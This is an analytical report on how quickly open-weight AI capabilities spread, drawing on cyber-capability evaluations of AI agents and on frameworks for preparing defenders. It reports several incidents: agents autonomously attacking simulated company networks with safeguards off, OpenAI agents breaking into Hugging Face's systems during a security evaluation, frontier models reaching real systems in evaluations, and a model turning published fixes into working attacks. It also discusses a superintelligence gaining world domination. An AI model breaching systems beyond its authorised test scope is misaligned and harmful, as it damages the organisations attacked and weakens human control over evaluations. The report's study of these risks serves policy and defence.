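In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. It compared them on four measures, including a set of graduate-level science questions and a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

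Epoch AI had published no newer measurement of this kind by late October 2026, but Meta's releases allow a rough check. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) places it slightly above GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. The frontier passed GLM-5.2's level on the ECI in November 2025. If the two indexes roughly agree, that level of capability took about 11 months to become available on desktop computers.

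Two such computers cost far more than a gaming card, so this does not show that Epoch AI's finding still holds for cheap hardware. In August Meta also released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and fits on one consumer card, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*. But Meta compared it only with other models of its size. The very best open-weight models need more than a desktop. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, more than the two Apple machines can hold between them.

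### The most capable developer willing to publish

The highest capability that an outsider can download at time $t$ is simply that of the best model anyone has published so far:

$$P(t) = \max_{j\ \text{published by}\ t} C_j$$

A leader that keeps its models closed has no direct effect on $P$, however capable they are. Publishing a model worse than one already available has no effect on $P$ either. $P$ can never fall, so a developer that stops publishing can only slow the growth of $P$.

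The number of capable builders still matters, because each is one more company that might publish. Suppose that $n$ developers can reach some level and each has an independent chance $q$ of releasing its model. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.2$, the probability that at least one developer publishes is 20% for one developer, 67% for five and 89% for ten. As training gets cheaper and $n$ grows, publication becomes likely even if most developers are reluctant. But developers don't decide independently. Companies react to one another, and a government could stop all the developers in its country at once.

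Secrecy among the leading developers has not stopped outsiders from getting capable models much sooner than they did after GPT-3. In 2022 Cottier thought it 70% likely that the top three developers of language models would publish less, as OpenAI soon did with GPT-4. He was also 90% sure that in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately. Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the frontier in early 2026.

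### Who publishes

Meta has changed course more than once. It began publishing its Llama models in February 2023. Fortune (2026) notes that this gave it influence over other developers, even while its rivals earned more by selling access. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary, which *Life After Llama* calls a significant loss for developers.

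In August 2026 Zuckerberg said that restricting open-source AI would be a mistake and that Meta would soon resume some releases (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October Meta announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. A few days later it published Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

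The leading Chinese developers have mostly kept publishing their model weights, although Alibaba withheld those of Qwen3-Max. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than any Western one released before Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the American company Reflection.

Muse Spark Open was a large step for American open-weight models, but it did not raise $P$, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were already available and scored higher. It matters for proliferation mainly as a reserve in case Chinese companies stop publishing. If they all stopped, people would keep the Chinese models they already had, and the public level would stay the same until Meta or another developer surpassed it. China's government seems unlikely to order such a stop soon, since Xi Jinping has publicly backed open weights.

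Followers have a commercial reason to publish their models that leaders lack. A company with a second-rate model can't charge much for access, but it can win users and influence by giving the model away. This reason weakens as the company approaches the frontier. Meta fits that pattern in 2026, selling its best model and giving away an older one. Llama 3.1 is a counterexample, because Meta published it even though it was level with the frontier.

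Publishers are also looking for ways to be paid. Meta's license requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate separate terms, and Lambert says other prominent developers of open models set similar limits so that they can collect a share from companies that host their models. Meta's license also includes an acceptable use policy. Such terms may matter to a hosting company that Meta could sue, but they will do little to deter a criminal who has downloaded the model.

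If publishing weights stays attractive only to companies some way behind the frontier, how far open-weight models lag depends on how well those companies keep up. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) says one way they do this is by buying sets of training tasks at a steep discount, after leading American companies have paid enormous sums for the same sets when new. Lambert expects this to work less well as the frontier moves into specialized fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where more of the data is private.

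### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open-weight models defend them on safety mainly with the marginal-risk argument. If a company publishes a model that is no better than one people can already download, the release seems to add little danger, because anyone who wants to misuse it could use the existing model instead.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the most careful version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask how much risk open models add compared with closed models and older technology such as search engines, without claiming that open models are harmless. They say an analyst should specify the threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defenses work, and then present evidence that open models make it worse. They also want the analyst to consider how easily people could defend against the added risk,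 and to state any assumptions.

Many warnings about open models at the time failed this test. Showing that a model can explain something dangerous is little evidence of added risk if a search engine can find the same explanation. But the test can also count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence of added risk in cybersecurity, but considerable added risk from open image generators that people used to make fake sexual pictures of real people.

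The argument is strong for Muse Spark Open, since more capable models were already public. But two models with equal scores can differ in how much harm they make possible. According to Lambert, Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones with similar performance and size, so a release that adds no new capability can still give more people access to existing capabilities. Releasing Muse Spark Open might also reduce the danger slightly, if people who would otherwise have run GLM-5.2 choose a model with more safety training.

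The comparison also assumes that the company's decision does not affect anyone else's. Meta may publish because Moonshot does, and a third company may then publish because Meta does. In that case, the full effect of a release includes the later releases it encourages, which no test of a single model can measure.

### What companies say about rivals' models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safeguards. It commits the company not to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its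 safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it.

There is a reasonable case for the clause, because safeguards inconvenience legitimate users and protect nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. If one company releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, a rival can satisfy the last condition with almost any safeguards. The only real constraint is then the check on overall risk, which OpenAI carries out itself.

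GLM-5.2 may come close to the situation OpenAI had in mind. It was a few months behind GPT-5.5 on cyber and biological tasks and refused none of SaferAI's requests, and Z.ai published no safety framework for it. Whether it counts as high-risk depends on where it falls on OpenAI's scale.

That scale does not change when rivals publish. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A new model that only matches GLM-5.2 could therefore still be "High". The clause lets OpenAI change how it responds to a dangerous capability, but not whether the capability counts as dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, keeps the 2021 comparison and says OpenAI will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework.

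Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It promised that if it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government for regulation.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, compares risks with a world that has no general-purpose AI. An attack counts only if people could not carry it out, or not at that scale or cost, without such AI. By this measure, Meta cannot discount a risk because a rival's open model already poses it. But one route to Meta's highest risk level, "critical", requires that releasing the model could "uniquely enable" an attack, and Meta could argue that its model does not do so if a rival's model enables the same attack.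 Meta also evaluates comparable models from other developers and reports the results beside its own, so whoever approves a release can also consider how much risk it would add beyond those models.

Meta is stricter about publishing parameters than about selling access. Before an open release, its testers must assume that attackers will retrain the model, so they train it on dangerous subjects themselves to find the limit of what it can do. Since retraining can remove refusals, a model that would be dangerous without safeguards should rarely pass. Meta said in October that Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds in a framework with a newer name.

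### Many small steps

The most serious objection to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases add up. If each company compares its new model only with the best one already available, each release becomes the baseline for the next.

The record of open-weight models from January 2025 to July 2026 shows how small steps can add up. The best score on the ECI rose from 139.7 points, set by DeepSeek's R1, to 157.3, set by Kimi K3. Under a rule that allowed any release up to 3 points above the best published model, six of the seven records after R1 listed earlier would have passed, with steps between 1.0 and 2.8 points. Only Kimi K3, with a step of 5.3 points, would have failed. The six smaller steps are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, so each company could truthfully have said that its model was hard to distinguish from the last. Together they added 12.3 points, nearly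 a year of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

If the rule had always measured from R1, DeepSeek's May 2025 update would have passed at 2.3 points, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking would have failed two months later at 5.1. Later models would not have been close to the limit.

These companies did not follow any such rule, and the index does not measure danger. A dozen small steps may all be harmless, or one may give amateurs a dangerous ability for the first time. A company that looks only at the size of each step could miss this, which is a good reason to measure from a fixed date, as OpenAI does with 2021.

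A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Every useful model will eventually be far more capable than the tools of 2021, and a company that keeps strict safeguards on capabilities anyone can download will burden its customers for little benefit. Kapoor and colleagues' version partly avoids the objection because it compares open models as a group with other technology, rather than each model with the one before it. The problem arises when a company applies the argument to its own releases one at a time.

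Both ways of counting are correct, but they suit different decisions. A single company can only affect what its own release adds, and if others will publish anyway, withholding its model may achieve little. A government can set rules for many companies at once, so it should care about the whole 12.3 points. Nobody is clearly responsible for that total. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly leave out open-weight models, and no American review could bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models.

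## Misuse: fixed danger levels and the time before they spread

An attacker needs only a model good enough for the job, so misuse depends mainly on whether a dangerous capability is available, regardless of how capable the leading model is.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner explained that a government rule aimed at the frontier only has to cover the few developers with the largest computing clusters, whereas a rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover everyone who can reach that capability. That group grows every year as costs fall.

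Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb steadily shrinking. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Real bombs have not become easier to make in this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, whereas a published model can spread without any such scarce material.

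The frontier still matters for misuse, because it sets the date when a danger begins and what defenders can use during the preparation time.

### The case for preparing

Toner calls preparation time an adaptation buffer. She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed tracking advanced chips, securing model parameters and adding safeguards to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Toner thinks trying to do this forever would require more and more surveillance and still fail. She would rather assume that each capability will spread and use the time before it does. She supports limited efforts to slow the spread, because they lengthen the buffer.

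Toner's buffer can begin before any model has the capability, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. Better forecasting therefore also lengthens the buffer, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous tasks.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what society could do in the time before a dangerous capability spreads. They divide the path to harm into the capability's development, its spread, its use, the first damage and the wider consequences. Most AI safety policy targets development and spread, while adaptation takes those as given and targets the later stages. It can make harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker, make an attack less likely to succeed, or limit the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks on hospitals, this could mean better detection and prosecution of intruders, repairs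 to software flaws, and backup power.

They recommend that companies release frontier models in stages, to give everyone else more time to adapt, and that governments encourage the use of the best models for defense. Both recommendations depend on the lag being long enough to be useful.

### The lag in cyber capabilities

The best measurements come from cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

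AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding software flaws and solving cryptography problems. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 call for three to ten years, and eight call for more than ten. AISI also tested whether the models could attack simulated company networks without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

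| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable closed model on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
| Cost of a full-length run on the network | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 |

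AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself. GLM-5.2 is the relevant model for misuse because attackers can choose the best open-weight model.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because there are far fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The networks have no security staff or defensive software, and the models face no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable than they looked. AISI adds that the results don't measure other capabilities.

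The costs use developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, but the 45-fold difference between V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 is still too large to ignore. Someone who pays 28 cents per task can go after many more targets than someone who pays $12.50, so a capability can become more dangerous just by getting cheaper.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a longer lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag may well have shrunk since then, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based mostly on one model. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capability, was 6 to 7 months behind. The methods differ, so this does not show that the lag grew again after July. A fair estimate of the lag in 2026 is about half a year.

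### Kimi K3

AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis, and did so in July with CAISI, its American counterpart. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs.

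K3 did less well on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that tests whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but did not achieve the most serious outcome in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long tasks but had no verified successes on a harder set of tasks.

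A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker with many targets, even though the best closed models achieved six or seven in ten. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 88% after 20. Real defenders would notice some of the failures and react, which would lower the attacker's odds by an amount that depends on how closely they are watching. It is also hard to name the date when a dangerous capability arrives, because a model that rarely succeeds may be useless to a spy with one target but good enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company pays.

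### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic said on 7 April that it was withholding the model from the public because it was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

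Anthropic instead gave access to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. This was close to the staged release Bernardi and colleagues had proposed, in which defenders get the frontier model first.

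Other leading developers caught up almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, and AISI counts both it and Mythos among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. RUSI, a British defense think tank, described Mythos in a commentary as one of a class of capabilities that was likely to spread. It noted that OpenAI already had a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and that a Chinese security company had reported progress with its own system. By August, four closed models that anyone could pay to use had completed The Last Ones.

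Those models run on their developers' servers with safeguards, which the testers had switched off. As AISI uses the term, preparation time lasts until a capability is available without such safeguards, usually in an open-weight model. Moonshot planned to publish K3's parameters by 27 July and has since done so, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If a single completed run of The Last Ones is the test, the capability took less than four months to spread.

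By a stricter test, open-weight models took longer to match Mythos Preview. K3 was far behind the best American models in July, but this doesn't show how far it was behind Mythos Preview, because the best American models had improved since April. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the best on the network by then. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag leaves the date open too. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was out, but counting back from the estimate's publication gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes Mythos Preview's release. If the usual lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

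### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, write repairs, and check new programs before releasing them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the model soon found flaws faster than people could verify them, report them to the software's maintainers, and get repairs written and installed.

There are clear signs that they repaired many flaws. In July Epoch AI reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos Preview. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed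 more than a thousand in one month.

Nobody knows how many of these repairs were due to the restricted release, because other models were also finding flaws and maintainers would have fixed some of them without any AI. The number of repairs is also weak evidence of how many flaws remain. But the companies with early access make software that billions of people use, so giving a few dozen organizations access could protect many people who never had it.

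A published security fix can also help attackers until users install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The preparation time for a newly fixed flaw may therefore be the few days or weeks it takes to deliver an update, however far open-weight models are behind the frontier.

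### Why the same model may help attackers more

Preparation time rests on the hope that a defender with a better model will beat an attacker with a worse one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes reasons to doubt this that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gave in September. An attack either works or it doesn't, so an AI agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded, but defense often has no such signal. Agents are also better at research when a computer can score each attempt, which suggests that Chismon is describing a general weakness of current models.

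Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the company it was meant to protect. An attacker loses little if an attack fails. Somebody has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it, and that person works much more slowly than the model. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarizing threat reports, and says organizations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

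This applies mostly to running a network. Software companies can test a repair before anyone depends on it, and Glasswing focused on that kind of work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* is accordingly more hopeful than Chismon about the long run. It introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond to attacks, and argues that organizations can prepare now in ways that will help defenders keep an advantage.

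Defenders can also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a security evaluation. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

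### What attackers have done so far

By September 2026, software makers had been releasing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using software originally made for testing defenses, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

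The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker didn't already have. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected entry point that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

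This is good evidence that misuse depends on models reaching a fixed level of capability, because these attackers did well with models that were merely good enough. Frontier models also often get into systems by simple means. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real ones during security evaluations, mostly through basic weaknesses such as exposed passwords.

It also means that the spring and summer preparations were partly for a different danger. Glasswing's partners were looking for unknown flaws in important software, while the autumn's attackers exploited known weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, in organizations that had not taken basic security precautions. That probably explains why Horne's agency could say in early November that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws, then report a rise in AI-assisted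 attacks three weeks later.

The rise began within about two months of K3's release and a few weeks after GLM-5.3's. The timing suggests that better open-weight models may have caused it, but doesn't prove it. The attack software was improving at the same time, and criminals need time to learn new tools. The NCSC did not publish a count. It describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so it may be missing attackers who take more trouble to stay hidden.

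### The next level

Frontier models have since moved on to harder targets. AISI built a new simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best models on The Last Ones in July, never broke in.

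Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. No security team monitored the test, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users face. Still, Zero Energy avoids one of the main objections to the earlier tests, that the builders had laid a path for the model to find.

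If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one of them could do the same by the spring or early summer of 2027. This date is approximate, because AISI warned in July that its lag estimate might not hold for the largest recent jumps. The NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the autumn attacks, an attack of this kind might succeed against organizations that have already taken basic security measures.

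### When defense takes years

Whether half a year is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they start $d$ months after a dangerous capability first appears, and fix half of whatever is still vulnerable every $h$ months. If the capability becomes widely available after $T$ months, the share still vulnerable on that day is

$$2^{-(T-d)/h}$$

The table assumes that defenders start after one month. The speeds are illustrative.

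| Time to fix half of what remains | Capability spreads after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 24 months | 92% | 84% | 77% |

A product that updates itself, such as a web browser, might belong in the top row, and a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff in the middle one. Delaying the spread from four months to seven reduces the vulnerable share by 11 points in the top row, 21 in the middle and 8 in the bottom. Restricting a model for a few more months therefore helps most where defenders are fairly slow, but makes little difference where they need years.

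Society is often slow to act even when the danger is obvious. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments and the public took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and mentions that a new technique could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also pessimistic about several new threats arriving at once. If a new danger appears every six months and each takes two years to prepare for, defenders will always be preparing for four at a time.

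Biology, where Pilz and colleagues fear that attackers have the advantage, probably belongs in the bottom row. A better model might design a vaccine, but people would still need time to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. Toner's suggestions for this field are mostly slow projects: vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many diseases, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems that detect outbreaks early.

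Defenders can start these projects without knowing exactly which pathogen an attacker would choose, so the work could begin long before a dangerous model appears. Toner thought in 2025 that it was already time to start. OpenAI had said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On that view, the preparation time in biology began more than a year and a half ago. Nobody has published a lag for biology comparable to AISI's lag for hacking, which can't be applied to biology.

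The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that nobody can detect biological misuse of a model that runs on local hardware. But a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a downloaded file can't supply by itself. Toner favors restricting access to such resources, as do Bernardi and colleagues. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could check customers' requests, and they could refuse dangerous ones without knowing which model the customer used. Nuclear nonproliferation worked in much the same way, by controlling a material that bomb builders needed.

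## Strategic stability: when a relative lead matters

A government may be worse off when a rival has a better model, because it has to consider what the rival could do to it with that model. Someone else's better model doesn't make a criminal worse off if the criminal's own model is good enough for the job.

Nuclear theorists divide strategic stability into crisis stability, where neither side would gain by attacking first in a confrontation, and arms-race stability, where neither would gain by building more or better weapons. A relative lead threatens stability only if it lets a state do something to its rival that it could not do if the two were level.

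### When a survivable arsenal is enough

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that nuclear weapons had made military superiority nearly worthless. If some of a state's weapons would survive any attack, it can destroy the attacker's cities in return, even if the attacker has twice as many warheads or better ones. On this view, the Soviet Union's four-year lag on the fission bomb stopped mattering once it had an arsenal that the United States could not wipe out.

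In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press object that a survivable arsenal may not stay survivable, because a rival with more accurate missiles and better sensors can threaten weapons that used to be safe. They also point out that both superpowers kept spending heavily on ways to destroy each other's arsenals during the Cold War, which is hard to explain if their leaders thought superiority was useless.

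A small calculation shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose a state has 100 weapons, and an attacker would destroy each one with probability $d$, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is $d^{100}$, which is about one in 38,000 if $d$ is 0.9, 37% if $d$ is 0.99, and 90% if $d$ is 0.999. An attacker's technology can therefore improve for decades while the chance of destroying the whole arsenal stays negligible, and then a modest further lead can make it likely. Real weapons are not independent targets, however, and a single submarine that the attacker can't find is enough to prevent a fully disarming strike.

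AI could affect this balance if a leader used it to find mobile launchers in satellite images or submarines in sonar recordings. Unless this or a similar method works, a follower with a survivable arsenal keeps its deterrent however far behind it is in AI, which limits what the leader can force it to do.

### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks that are contests

Jervis argues, in effect, that destruction has a ceiling beyond which more capability adds nothing. Some uses of AI, such as reading handwritten digits, also have a ceiling. As leaders approach it, falling costs let followers catch up.

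Other uses, such as automated trading, are contests in which even a small lead over an opponent can bring large gains. The same may be true of attacks on well-defended computer networks. For instance, GPT-6 Astra could break into Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

A leader can also stay dominant after its rivals' models catch up. Pilz and colleagues mention companies that build AI into products their customers already depend on, or use early profits to achieve economies of scale. A leader with more chips can also run more copies of an equally good model, which may matter more to a government than customer loyalty.

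The comparison with nuclear deterrence fits some uses of AI but not others, and a government can't easily tell in advance whether it will fit a new capability. A cautious government may therefore treat every new capability as a contest, which gives it a reason to race.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could ever catch up. He called this a decisive strategic advantage, which a project has when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

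He compares the leader's head start with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival has properly begun, and can use its AI to stop the rival. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, buy or steal what they need, and several will probably go through the transition together.

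Current lags are short by this standard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A transition that took two years would therefore involve several companies and at least two countries. But when AI speeds up research, a lag of a few months becomes a larger gap in capability.

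To dominate the world, a leader with a better model would also have to disarm or intimidate nuclear-armed states, or offer them something, before they acted against it. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence might find ways to do this that nobody has thought of. That is possible, but its likelihood is hard to judge.

### RAND's model of a permanent economic lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks a similar question about economies. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic policy that would restore the balance. It doesn't require force or any wish to dominate.

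The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or alliances. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology ($x$), the amount of work they give to AI ($z$), the hardware they run it on ($h$) and ordinary capital per person, such as factories ($k$). Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means parity and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The income gap is

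$$y = 0.3\,k + 0.7\,(x + z)$$

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so a shortage of workers never holds an economy back. If investors respond quickly to better technology, $k$ soon equals $x+z$, and so does the income gap. If they respond slowly, this takes years.

The leader begins with a head start lasting between three months and two years. Once that has faded, the gaps in quality and deployment change each year by

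$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \lambda_z z + \rho x$$

The numbers $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ describe how each gap changes on its own. They are negative if knowledge leaks to the follower and the follower's businesses adopt AI too. At $\lambda_x = -0.14$, for instance, half of a quality gap disappears in five years. The other two numbers measure effects that favor the leader. $\beta$ is how much developers learn from wide use of their AI, and $\rho$ is how much more people use AI when it gets better.

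Hardware and reinvestment come next. A lead in deployment can't stay larger than the lead in hardware for long, because the leader needs chips to run its AI. The hardware gap changes by

$$\dot{h} = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly a higher income turns into faster growth in chips and data centers.

As long as hardware does not limit deployment, the gaps close only if

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x \lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

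In words, the forces that spread technology to the follower must be stronger than the loop in which use improves AI and better AI gets more use. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The second condition then always fails, because Sytsma takes $\lambda_z$ to be negative.

If hardware does limit deployment and investors respond quickly, $h$ takes the place of $z$ in the first equation. The main condition for convergence becomes

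$$\lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu) > \beta\mu$$

so the spread of technology now competes with a different loop, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. Slow investment in ordinary capital mostly delays divergence, without preventing it.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several imagined futures. The table gives both sides of each condition for three of them, calculated from Sytsma's parameters.

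| Imagined future | Hardware not limiting: $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ against $\beta\rho$ | Hardware limiting: $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$ against $\beta\mu$ | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.063 against 0.005 | 0.060 against 0.0005 | The gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.023 against 0.080 | 0.015 against 0.010 | The gap persists but stays bounded |
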